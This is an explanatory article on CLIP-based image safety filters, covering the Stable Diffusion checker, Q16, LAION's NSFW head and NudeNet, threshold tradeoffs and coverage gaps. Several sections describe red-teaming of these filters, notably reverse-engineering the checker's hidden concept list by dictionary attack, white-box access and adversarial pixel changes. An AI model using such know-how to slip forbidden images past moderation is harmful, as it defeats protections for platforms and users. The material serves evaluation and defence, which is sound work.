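# Evasion of CLIP-based image safety filters and moderation classifiers

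## What CLIP is and why it became an image filter

An image safety filter is a program that decides whether a picture breaks the rules of the service that shows it. Text-to-image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions (prompts), made such filters harder to build because a generator can produce forbidden pictures that aren't in any database of known pictures. Many developers responded by building filters on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. These filters use CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers. They block the picture if those numbers are too close to the numbers for a forbidden idea, or if a small classifier on top of CLIP labels the picture unsafe. Evasion means getting forbidden content past the filter.

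### Learning from captions

Earlier image classifiers learned from pictures that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used captions instead. They collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet, searching for text that contained any of 500,000 words and phrases and keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase. They first trained a model to predict each caption word by word, but it learned slowly because very different sentences can accompany the same photograph. Training a model on the easier task of matching pictures in a group to their captions was about four times as efficient as training it to predict even the caption's words without their order.

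CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, called an embedding. Both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions, so CLIP can compare any picture with any text. It scores the comparison by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Training runs on batches of N picture-caption pairs. Write s<sub>ij</sub> for the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j. The quantity that training pushes down, the contrastive loss, is then

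$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for picture i, out of all N captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the right picture for caption i, out of all N pictures. The loss falls when true pairs score high and mismatched pairs score low. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so the model had to distinguish each picture's caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

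The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities, and training adjusts it too. At its starting value of 0.07, a caption with a cosine similarity 0.05 higher than another's gets about twice the probability. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ, the factor that multiplies the similarities, at 100. At that cap, the same difference makes the caption about 150 times as probable as the other.

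After enough batches, the embedding of "a photo of a dog" lies near those of dog pictures. No one has to define a dog for this to happen, because captions that mention dogs often accompany such pictures and the loss pulls the two together. The loss only compares similarities, so adding the same amount to every similarity in a batch leaves L unchanged. Training therefore gives no fixed meaning to a cosine of, for example, 0.3. This does not matter for picking the best of several captions, but the builder of a filter that blocks everything above a cut-off has to find that cut-off by experiment.

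### From a caption to a cheap filter

To classify pictures with CLIP, a developer writes a short text for each category, runs the texts through the text encoder once and stores the results. Each new picture then goes through the image encoder and is assigned the category whose stored text is closest. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. This matched ResNet-50, an established network, though CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labelled pictures ResNet-50 had learned from. Putting the category name into "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging 80 different phrasings added another 3.5.

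CLIP appeals for safety work because whoever writes the policy can describe a forbidden idea in words instead of collecting thousands of example pictures. Collecting them is slow and unpleasant, and Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that for some categories possessing the data is illegal. With CLIP, the policy writer stores the embedding of the description, called the concept vector, so adding a rule takes one more line of text.

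CLIP filters also need little computation to run. Each check takes one pass through the image encoder, plus a few hundred multiplications for each concept on the list. The check that shipped with the image generator Stable Diffusion compares every finished picture with 17 stored vectors, a step that Boykis (2022) called "amazingly fast". Speed matters a lot for the largest image services. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) puts the output of OpenAI's image tools at about 4 billion pictures a week, or roughly 6,600 every second.

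A developer who has labelled pictures can train a classifier head, a small layer that turns the embedding into a safe or unsafe verdict. Radford and colleagues compared linear classifiers trained on labelled examples with CLIP using only written descriptions of the categories. In the median dataset, the descriptions did as well as a linear classifier trained on 5.4 labelled examples per category, though the figure ranged from under 1 to 184. Linear classifiers trained on the full training sets usually scored 10 to 25 points higher than the descriptions.

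OpenAI's *Model Card* for the version of CLIP that many filters use calls every deployed use "out of scope", because results vary so much with the choice of categories. LAION, a group that trains open reproductions of CLIP, repeats the warning for one of its own models. Radford and colleagues used CLIP to sort photographs of faces with a list of labels that included crime-related and non-human ones, and 35.0% of the children aged 3 to 9 received a crime-related or non-human label. Adding the label "child" reduced that to 4.3%, with the same photographs and encoder.

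In another of their tests, which was closer to a filter's task, CLIP picked the right description for stills from surveillance cameras 91.8% of the time. When the options included one that was nearly right, such as the same car park with a car of another colour, accuracy dropped to 51.1%. Content policies require many such distinctions, for example between a medical picture and a sexual one, or a film still and a real injury. OpenAI also crawled only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images, so the training data probably contained relatively little of the material that filters now use CLIP to find. Developers adopted it anyway. A copy of the model card from August 2026 shows about 6.4 million downloads in the preceding month, for all purposes.

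### Where a filter can sit

An image service can check the prompt, a picture the user uploads for editing, or the finished picture before the user sees it. CLIP can be used for all three checks because it has one encoder for text and another for images.

Checking the prompt takes the least compute, because the service can refuse a request before generating an image. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides such checks into lists of banned words and trained classifiers. The user controls every word of the prompt and can try again after a refusal. The check also has to predict what an image will show before it exists, and the prediction can be wrong even when nobody intends harm. Zhang and colleagues found that many prompts in older test collections led to unsafe images mainly because of vague wording and the generator's randomness. A CLIP-based check is also limited because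 OpenAI neither trained nor evaluated CLIP for languages other than English.

A user who uploads an image controls every pixel, so they can add an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels computed to change a model's output. They can also combine a harmless photograph with a harmless-looking instruction to request something forbidden, and a filter that checks each one separately will miss it.

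Programs that inspect the finished picture are called safety checkers. Users of a hosted service control that picture only indirectly, through the prompt, the uploads and whatever settings the service exposes. This stage is the best place for the service to catch a misleading prompt, because the checker classifies the picture regardless of how the user asked for it. The drawback is that the service has already spent the computation needed to generate the picture. Someone who runs an open generator at home controls the whole pipeline, including whether the check runs, so a safety checker there protects against little besides accidents.

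### Three ways to fail

A false negative is a forbidden image that the filter passes, and a false positive is a permitted image that it blocks. These terms describe the outcome but not the cause, and the right fix depends on the cause.

Sometimes a filter passes an image because its policy never covered that kind of content. Zhang and colleagues read the usage policies of seven image platforms and technology companies and drew up 6 categories of risk with 14 subcategories, including drugs, trademarked logos and political figures. A filter with concept vectors only for nudity will pass a counterfeit logo. It is working as its builder intended, and the fix is to add more concepts to its list. A test that counts the logo as a successful evasion measures the difference between the test's policy and the filter's.

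In other cases, the policy covers the content but the filter misjudges an ordinary picture, either flagging one that is allowed or missing one that is prohibited. A hobbyist on the fast.ai forum reported in *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker* that the Stable Diffusion checker had flagged a picture of a toy flying a plane. Better thresholds or more training data can reduce such errors, and a representative sample of everyday traffic will show how common they are.

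An attacker may also try to make the filter misjudge by rewording a prompt or altering pixels. Testing on a sample of everyday traffic reveals little about how well the filter resists such attacks, because the attacker looks for the rare inputs it gets wrong. A filter that errs on one picture in a thousand may look excellent in that test but fail against someone who has a method for finding those pictures.

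The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker knows. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) give the usual definitions in *X-Transfer Attacks*. In a white-box setting, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights (the numbers that training produced). In a black-box setting, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can either send the model many inputs and observe its outputs, or work on a substitute model and hope that the result also fools the real one. This second effect is called transfer. Huang and colleagues consider it more practical because it avoids a large number of suspicious queries.

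A CLIP-based filter can fall between the two settings because anyone can download OpenAI's encoder. If a service builds its filter on that encoder and keeps only the concept list and thresholds secret, an attacker already has nearly all of it, so it would be a mistake to test the filter as a black box.

### CLIP filters in late 2026

CLIP-based checks remain a standard part of open-source image software. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library of image generators, lists a safety checker among the components of its Stable Diffusion pipeline, along with a CLIP image processor that prepares pictures for the checker. MindSpore Lab's *Stable Diffusion Safe* documents the same two components in a version of the library for another machine-learning framework. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the research group that shared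 the checker, lists CLIP as the parent model. In a copy from June 2026, the card's entries for training data, testing data and results all still read "More information needed".

Companies that host open models use safety checkers too. Replicate's *Safety checking* describes one that the company turns on for anyone who runs the image generators SDXL or Flux through its website, and acknowledges that the checker is sometimes too restrictive. All these documents establish that the checks ship with the software, but it is unknown how many operators leave them on.

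Researchers also use CLIP in their own studies. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP similarity to remove near-duplicate prompts from their collection and to check whether generators still followed their prompts after safety modifications. A study of evasion also needs a judge, the person or model that decides whether an output breaks the policy. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) lists two CLIP-based classifiers, CLIP-NSFW and Q16-CLIP, among the judges that earlier work used most. A picture that fools a CLIP-based filter may well fool a CLIP-based judge too, and the study would then undercount the filter's failures.

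The large commercial services have moved to layered safeguards. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 all combine prompt classifiers, moderation of the finished picture and a generator trained to avoid prohibited content. The most detailed public description is OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of September 2026. A language model first compares the request with the policy. A "safety reasoning model" that handles both text and pictures then checks all of the generator's inputs and, at the end, the finished picture. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card from April describes the same input and output checks by such a model.

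OpenAI tested the September system on prompts it had written to produce violations. With the stronger of the two generators, 77.0% of the prompts led to harmless pictures, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced forbidden pictures that the filters missed. For sexual content, the filters blocked 89.1% and missed 0.52%, which is consistent with a single miss in 193 prompts. For depictions of wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2% and missed 2.86%, so more than a fifth of the pictures they should have stopped got through. The samples are small and come from a fixed set of prompts, and OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors.

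OpenAI describes what the safety reasoning model does but not its architecture, and much of the market does the same. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers a free service that other companies can call, which takes text and images and returns a score for each category of harm. For child sexual abuse material, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes matching files against fingerprints of known material and using a classifier from an outside organisation, Thorn, to detect new material. *CSAM Detection*, from the moderation company Hive, describes a classifier Hive sells that computes embeddings, deletes the original files and judges from the embeddings alone, which is the same two-step design as a classifier head on CLIP.

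Fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for this last purpose, and Tech Policy Press argues that their makers have little incentive to publish how well the classifiers work. This may be changing, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a model card for an OpenAI classifier.

Some of these systems may still contain CLIP. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that several well-known models that answer questions about pictures, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, use a CLIP image encoder. A service that replaces its CLIP filter with such a model could therefore keep the old encoder and any weakness it has to altered pixels.

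## Building the filter from concept lists or trained classifiers

The safety checker in Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses a written list of forbidden concepts instead of a trained classifier. Its developers added it three days before the model's public release in August 2022 and did not document how it worked. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) reverse-engineered the checker from its source code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

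### How the Stable Diffusion checker reaches a verdict

The checker rescales the finished picture's pixel values to resemble those of CLIP's training pictures. It passes the result through the image encoder of ViT-L/14, one of the CLIP models that OpenAI released, to get an embedding of 768 numbers. The checker computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and each of 20 stored embeddings, which the developers made by running words and short phrases through CLIP's text encoder. Seventeen of these are concept vectors for forbidden content, and the other three are for "special care" concepts, which all describe children.

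Each stored vector has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If the picture's similarity to any of the 17 concept vectors exceeds that concept's threshold, the checker blocks the picture. Similarity to a special care concept lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01 but does not block the picture by itself, since most pictures of children are harmless.

To write this as a formula, let v be the picture's embedding. Let c<sub>i</sub> be the i-th concept vector and t<sub>i</sub> its threshold, and let s<sub>j</sub> be the j-th special care vector and u<sub>j</sub> its threshold. The checker first sets the tightening a:

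$$a=\begin{cases}0.01 & \text{if }\cos(v,s_j)>u_j\text{ for at least one }j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It then blocks the picture if

$$\max_{i=1,\dots,17}\left[\cos(v,c_i)-t_i+a\right]>0$$

The quantity in square brackets is the margin by which the picture exceeds a threshold. Suppose a much smaller filter has only two concepts and one special care concept, and four pictures get the following invented scores:

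| Picture | Concept 1 (threshold 0.19) | Concept 2 (threshold 0.21) | Special care (threshold 0.20) | a | Largest margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.204 | 0.120 | 0 | −0.006 | pass |
| B | 0.150 | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.01 | +0.004 | block |
| C | 0.140 | 0.160 | 0.260 | 0.01 | −0.040 | pass |
| D | 0.195 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0 | +0.005 | block |

Pictures A and B have the same similarity scores for the two forbidden concepts, but the filter blocks only B, because B also resembles a picture of a child. Picture C, which could be an ordinary photograph of a child, triggers the tightening but still passes. The filter blocks D for a similarity of 0.195 but passes A with 0.204, because the two scores are for concepts with different thresholds.

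The rule uses only the largest margin, so a picture that falls just short of all 17 thresholds passes, as does one that comes close to only one. A classifier trained on examples could learn that many near misses together are suspicious.

CLIP tends to give modest scores to a picture and a text even when they match, which is why the thresholds, at about 0.2, look low for a scale that ends at 1. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a dataset of more than five billion captioned pictures, which kept an English caption if its similarity to the picture was above 0.28 on a smaller CLIP model. Tightening a threshold of 0.19 by 0.01 widens the blocked region around the concept vector only slightly, from 79.0 to 79.6 degrees. The number of verdicts this changes depends on how many pictures score between 0.18 and 0.19, and the checker's model card gives no test results.

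### Details in the code that change the result

In the published code, which Boykis reproduces, a special care match sets the tightening to 0.01, but the pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix reverses the two values. A developer who copied the pseudocode would tighten the filter for every picture except those that resemble a child.

The code also has a bug that can weaken the filter when an operator tries to make it stricter. The tightening starts at 0, and according to a comment in the code, operators can raise it to get a stronger filter, though this also blocks more harmless pictures. But when a picture matches a special care concept, the code sets the tightening to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it. If an operator has raised the starting value to 0.03, a match lowers it to 0.01, which makes the filter more lenient for the pictures that should get the strictest check. An operator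 who changes the starting value should also change the later line so that it adds 0.01 to that value.

The checker's similarity function is confusingly named "cosine_distance", although a higher value means that the picture and the concept are more alike. The code rounds each margin to three decimal places, so a picture that exceeds a threshold by less than 0.0005 passes.

When the checker blocks a picture, it returns a black image and a message that suggests trying again with a different prompt or random seed. It computes a score for every concept but passes on only the yes-or-no result. Boykis got a black square after asking for a picture with dolphins and couldn't see which concept the picture had matched. Rando and colleagues published an online notebook that shows the matching concepts for any picture, which is much more useful for investigating a false positive than the result alone.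 A builder can provide the same information by logging the checker's scores.

### Why hiding the words protected little

The developers published the 20 vectors but not the words they encode. The code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* has only placeholders for the vectors, filled with ones. The real vectors come with the downloaded model weights, as rows of numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

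Rando and colleagues recovered the words by guessing. They took candidates from the 10,000 most common English words, published lists of offensive words, names of body parts and the names of large Reddit forums. They ran each candidate through the same CLIP text encoder and compared the result with the stored vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the word. Running the list took about a minute on a graphics card that costs less than a dollar to rent. By also guessing some phrases manually, they recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. They also recovered two of the three special care concepts exactly.

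Security researchers call this a dictionary attack, an old way to recover weak passwords. A website usually stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, that is hard to reverse. An attacker can still hash a list of likely passwords and look for a match. A long random password is safe from this attack because no realistic list contains it. The words that a nudity filter might use are few and easy to guess, so an attacker can recover them in the same way.

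CLIP embeddings are also much easier to search than real hashes, because texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A good hash function gives unrelated results for similar inputs, so you can't tell how close a wrong guess was. When no single word matched a vector exactly, Rando and colleagues looked at the ten closest words and combined them into phrases, which is how they found several of the two-word concepts.

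An attacker does not need the words to evade the filter, because the vectors and thresholds are enough to compute its output for any image, as often as the attacker likes. Hiding the words mainly affected developers who were deciding whether to use the filter, because they could not read the list and see that it covered only sexual content. It also makes the filter harder to maintain, because an operator who switches to a different encoder needs the original words to compute new concept vectors.

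The developers gave two reasons for hiding the list. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert proposed text for the model card saying that the concepts are "intentionally hidden to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". DeepInfra's *stable diffusion v1 4*, a copy of the card on a hosting company's website, has the same wording. The first reason is understandable, though a content warning above the list would have achieved much the same. As for the second, the filter was reverse-engineered within two months of the public release.

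After publishing their paper, Rando and colleagues learned that LAION had the list in plain text in a public repository, which the checker's documentation did not link to. They used it to confirm their results and fill in the missing concepts. They could not explain why the checker uses only three of the five special care concepts on LAION's list.

The model card text is also a poor substitute for the list because it describes the checker as comparing the "class probability" of harmful concepts, but the code computes cosine similarities. It calls the thresholds "hand-engineered" and does not mention which pictures the developers used to choose them. An evaluator therefore has to read the code and test the thresholds independently.

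### Learning the concept vectors from pictures

A concept list needs no example pictures, but the builder has to guess which words will have embeddings close to those of forbidden pictures. With labelled pictures, the builder can fit the filter to examples instead. CLIP's encoder can stay fixed while the builder trains only a small classifier on its embeddings, which takes far less computation than retraining the encoder.

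Q16 is closest to the concept list. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) built it to help people document image datasets, and described it in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*. It is named after a question in a standard questionnaire for dataset creators, which asks whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening. They began with two sentences, one about "something positive" and one about "something negative", and assigned each picture to the closer sentence. This worked well for one class and less well for the other, which suggested that the wording was not ideal.

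They therefore stopped looking for better words and changed the embeddings directly. Starting from the embeddings of the two sentences, a training program repeatedly made small changes to the numbers that reduced the errors on labelled pictures. The results are vectors that play the part of sentences but need not correspond to any real text. If z<sub>−</sub> is the vector for inappropriate pictures and z<sub>+</sub> the vector for acceptable ones, Q16 labels a picture inappropriate when

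$$\cos(v,z_-)>\cos(v,z_+)$$

Q16 compares two similarities for the same picture, so it needs no cut-off, unlike the Stable Diffusion checker. If something about the picture raises both similarities by the same amount, the classification doesn't change.

Q16 is equivalent to a linear classifier. With both vectors scaled to length 1, its condition can be rearranged as v · (z<sub>−</sub> − z<sub>+</sub>) > 0, which divides all possible embeddings with one flat boundary. In ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, the two CLIP models that did best in the original tests, each embedding has 512 numbers, so training adjusts only 1,024 numbers. This helps explain why 60 labelled pictures were enough to bring models of this type above 90% accuracy.

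The labels came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which contains 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people rated from 1 (immoral) to 5 (moral). Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as inappropriate examples and the 712 above 3.5 as acceptable ones, leaving out the 1,267 in between. The accuracy figure therefore excludes pictures without a clear leaning in the ratings, which a filter in use also has to judge.

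A filter built from moral ratings can also flag pictures that a content policy would allow. Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on the 1.33 million pictures of ImageNet, and it flagged 40,501 of them, even though the team had restricted the inappropriate examples to ratings below 1.5 for this run. The categories with the most flagged pictures were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, but Q16 also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders, which few services forbid. Schramowski and colleagues warned that Q16 may mainly reflect the moral views of the people who rated the pictures, and they advised dataset creators to review what it flags instead of deleting it automatically.

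A learned vector is harder to explain than a word. If the Stable Diffusion checker blocks a picture, an operator who knows the list can see which concept it matched. With Q16, the operator can see only that the picture was closer to one learned vector than to another. To change Q16's policy, the builder has to change the training pictures and learn new vectors.

### Training a head on the embedding

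A classifier head with more than one layer can draw a curved boundary between safe and unsafe embeddings. To label its dataset, LAION first trained a separate image classifier that did not use CLIP, then switched to a multi-layer head that reads CLIP embeddings. The switch made sense because LAION was computing ViT-L/14 embeddings for the whole dataset anyway, which took a week on 32 high-end graphics processors, and the head can use them to score billions of pictures without opening the files again. It returns a number between 0 and 1. Higher numbers mean the picture is more likely to be "not safe for work" (NSFW), which here mainly means nudity and sexual content.

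LAION gathered about 682,000 training pictures in five groups. It counted two groups, ordinary pictures and drawings, as safe, and the other three, all sexual, as unsafe. About 40% of the pictures were in the unsafe groups. To collect the pictures, LAION searched one of its earlier datasets for those whose CLIP embeddings were close to keywords for each group, then added pictures from an art collection and an anime collection. It did not label most of the pictures individually.

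This was an easy way to get a large training set, but it made the labels depend on the same encoder that the head relies on. If CLIP places some kind of explicit picture far from the relevant keywords, the search will miss it and the head will have few examples of it to learn from. The head may still do better than the keywords, because it learns from how the retrieved pictures are distributed and not just from where the words lie. But LAION's training set cannot be used to measure how many of CLIP's blind spots remain. Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, warns that the training data "cannot be used as test" because people had not checked all of it, and offers a separate, hand-labelled test set. The accuracy figures in the appendix of *LAION-5B* are for the earlier classifier, not the CLIP-based head.

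The head works only with the encoder it was trained on. LAION trained a separate version for the smaller ViT-B/32 model, whose embeddings have 512 numbers instead of 768. NVIDIA's tool for screening image datasets offers LAION's head, and its manual page, *NSFW Classifier*, specifies ViT-L/14 embeddings scaled to a standard length. The cosine rule in the Stable Diffusion checker does this scaling itself. A head may not, and a developer who forgets to scale the embeddings may get scores that look plausible but are wrong.

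Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) built the multi-headed classifier in *Unsafe Diffusion* to identify what kind of unsafe picture a generator had produced. They trained five small heads on the same CLIP embedding, one each for sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures. Each head produces a separate yes-or-no output, so a service that allows political pictures can ignore that head and keep the others. It can also add a sixth head without retraining the first five.

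Qu and colleagues trained their classifier on generated pictures, the kind a safety checker has to judge. They took 200 pictures from each of four sets of prompts, three of them chosen as likely to produce unsafe results. Three of the researchers labelled all 800 pictures, and each picture got the majority label. The researchers' agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had agreed on the categories in advance but still often disagreed about individual pictures, and that uncertainty carries over to a classifier trained on their votes.

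The small number of examples is a bigger limitation. Only 35 of the 800 pictures were hateful and 45 violent, and Qu and colleagues kept 40% of the collection for testing. If the hateful pictures were split in the same proportion, the hateful head had about 21 positive examples. Those probably don't cover all the symbols, caricatures and memes that a hate policy forbids. The head can make up for the missing examples only to the extent that CLIP already places such pictures together.

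The same study suggests that the training pictures matter more than the type of classifier. When Qu and colleagues retrained Q16 on their own pictures, its F1 score, which reflects both missed pictures and false alarms, rose from 0.59 to 0.80. The new heads scored 0.82, but a difference of 0.02 means little with 320 test pictures. Someone with a few hundred labelled pictures could reasonably choose either design and put the remaining effort into better labels.

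The extra flexibility of a head may be worth having when there is more data. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) later trained heads for 11 categories in *UnsafeBench*, using part of a collection of about 10,000 labelled pictures. Each head had roughly 296,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,536 for a pair of Q16-style vectors on the same encoder. They also counted pictures from the other ten categories as safe when training each head, so the violence head, for example, had to learn to distinguish violence from nudity rather than to detect unsafe content in general.

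No head can recover information that the encoder has discarded. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to a medical photograph and a sexual one, more labels will not separate them. The Stable Diffusion checker, LAION's detector and the default version of Q16 all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so a service that runs all three classifies the same embedding three times. The filters can have different decision boundaries, but an error in the embedding affects them all.

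### NudeNet as a comparison without CLIP

NudeNet is an open-source nudity detector that does not use CLIP. Researchers often test it alongside CLIP-based filters, partly because the comparison can help show which failures come from CLIP's encoder. Qu and colleagues tested the older NudeNet classifier in *UnsafeBench*. It uses an image-recognition network called Xception, and they report that it was trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled pictures. It learned features specifically for recognising nudity, whereas CLIP learned general features from captions. But the training pictures and labels also differ, so if NudeNet detects nudity that a CLIP filter misses, the encoder may not be the reason.

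The current *NudeNet* package provides a detector that draws a box around each body part it finds and gives it a label and a score, with separate labels for covered and exposed parts. The operator can write a policy using those labels, for example by allowing an exposed belly and blocking exposed genitals. An operator who disagrees with a verdict can look at the box to see what the detector found, which is not possible with a CLIP embedding of the whole picture. NudeNet only covers nudity, however, so it cannot filter violence or hate. The project also depends on a maintainer who has little time for it and is looking for help.

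Q16 has the opposite gap. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) explains that Q16 does poorly on explicit nudity because the moral ratings database contains hardly any. That study therefore ran both classifiers and counted a picture as inappropriate if either flagged it. For NudeNet, it counted only exposed genitals, a more permissive policy than many services have. Combining the classifiers this way catches more inappropriate pictures, but it also includes the false alarms from both.

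*ShieldCLIP* (2026), a project to make CLIP itself safer, still used NudeNet and Q16 to label generated training pictures automatically, and treated a picture as safe only if both classified it as safe. Unsafe pictures that both classifiers miss therefore enter the training data labeled as safe.

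## Setting thresholds and checking what the filter covers

The builder of a filter that scores pictures has to choose the score at which it starts blocking them. This threshold determines how many forbidden pictures get through and how many harmless ones the filter blocks. It has no effect on kinds of content the filter doesn't score, so an evaluator also has to check which kinds the filter covers.

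### What moving a threshold trades

At a given threshold, a filter's recall is the share of unsafe pictures it blocks, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless pictures it blocks. Lowering the threshold can only add pictures to the blocked set, so neither rate can fall and both usually rise.

Suppose a service generates 1,000,000 pictures, 1% of them unsafe, and its filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. The filter blocks 9,000 of the 10,000 unsafe pictures and misses 1,000. It also blocks 2% of the 990,000 harmless pictures, which is 19,800. Because harmless pictures outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1, more than two thirds of the blocked pictures are harmless, even though the filter allows 98% of harmless pictures.

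Precision is the share of blocked pictures that really are unsafe. If π is the share of all pictures that are unsafe (the base rate), R the recall and f the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}$$

which gives 31% here. The table adds two other thresholds for the same filter, with invented rates:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Unsafe blocked | Unsafe missed | Harmless blocked | Precision |
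|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 0.5% | 7,500 | 2,500 | 4,950 | 60% |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 500 | 49,500 | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle blocks another 1,500 unsafe pictures and 14,850 harmless ones, or about 10 harmless pictures for each unsafe one. Lowering it again, from middle to low, blocks about 59 harmless pictures for each additional unsafe one. That second step makes sense only if showing one unsafe picture does more damage than blocking 59 harmless ones. Most services would accept that tradeoff for sexual pictures of children, but few would for mild gore, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category.

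The base rate depends on who is using the service. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image generators on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures and ran safety classifiers on the results. With ordinary prompts, the classifiers labelled about 1% of the output unsafe regardless of the training data, and the team attributes even that to classifier noise. With prompts chosen to elicit unsafe content, 22.8% of the pictures from the generator trained on the unmodified collection were unsafe. The filter in the middle row would have a precision of 93% at that base rate, but only 4% at a base rate of 0.1%. A filter that looks very precise when tested with hostile prompts can therefore be wrong about most of the pictures it blocks for ordinary users.

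The share of pictures that a filter flags can differ greatly from the base rate. The filter in the example flags 2.88% of pictures when 1% are unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues ran four classifiers on the same 7.94 million generated pictures. Three were guard models, which are vision-language models that read an image and a written policy and return a safety verdict. Among these, LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of the pictures and LlamaGuard 3 flagged 12.76%. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 2.43%, or about 193,000 pictures, and LlavaGuard classified roughly 165,000 of those as safe. LlavaGuard's policy includes nudity and sexual content, so a difference in coverage doesn't explain this disagreement. Someone would have to label the pictures by hand to determine which of the two was wrong.

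Measuring a filter's recall takes many hand labels when unsafe pictures are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 10,000 pictures contains only about 100 unsafe ones. If the filter blocks 90 of them, its true recall could be from about 83% to 94%, or roughly 600 to 1,700 misses per million pictures. Labelling mostly high-scoring pictures saves work, but the sample will then contain few of the unsafe pictures that scored low, which are the misses the builder wants to count.

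Published results can depend on the threshold more than is apparent. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a guard model that returns a continuous risk score and converts it to a verdict with a different threshold for each benchmark. A service gets mixed traffic that isn't labeled by the benchmark it resembles, so it has to set its thresholds in advance and should expect somewhat worse results.

### Content that the filter does not cover

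Rando and colleagues found that all 17 concepts in the Stable Diffusion checker are sexual. When they asked the generator for violent and gory pictures in plain words, the checker blocked none of them. It had no rule against violence, so this was a gap in coverage rather than evasion. Violent pictures of children also passed, because the special care concepts only tighten the thresholds for those 17 concepts. Lowering all the thresholds would have blocked a lot of swimwear without adding a filter for violence.

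Zhang and colleagues measured gaps of this kind category by category. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the risky prompts from their collection, generated two pictures for each prompt and put different filters behind the generator. A prompt counted as a failure if at least one of its two pictures got past the filter and showed the forbidden content, according to a vision-language model that had a description of what to look for. The figures below are the percentages of prompts that failed, for two CLIP-based filters:

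| Category | No filter | LAION's detector | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6 | 17.2 | 83.4 |
| Weapons and conflict | 84.6 | 81.6 | 36.5 |
| Bloody content | 67.6 | 67.0 | 18.0 |
| Drug crimes | 74.1 | 72.6 | 24.7 |
| Trademarked logos | 73.7 | 73.7 | 72.0 |
| Political figures | 91.4 | 91.2 | 75.7 |

LAION's detector works well against pornography but catches almost nothing else. Q16 is much better at catching weapons, blood and drugs but lets most pornography through. The default versions of both use the same CLIP encoder, so the difference comes from what their builders trained them to detect. A customer who knows only that a service uses a CLIP-based safety filter therefore knows very little about what it blocks.

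Neither image filter helps with logos. When Zhang and colleagues combined both filters with a text classifier and a list of banned words, 2.3% of the logo prompts got through, the same share as with the word list alone. They wrote that list for the categories in their own collection, so a service shouldn't expect a downloaded list to work as well.

Adding missing concepts to the filter improves its coverage, but each new concept brings its own false positives. If each of 17 concepts wrongly flags 0.12% of harmless pictures and no two flag the same picture, the filter wrongly flags about 2%. Doubling the list at the same thresholds could double that to 4%. The builder can avoid this by raising the thresholds, but that lowers recall for the existing concepts. Overlap between concepts makes the actual increase in false positives smaller, but only a test on harmless pictures will show by how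 much.

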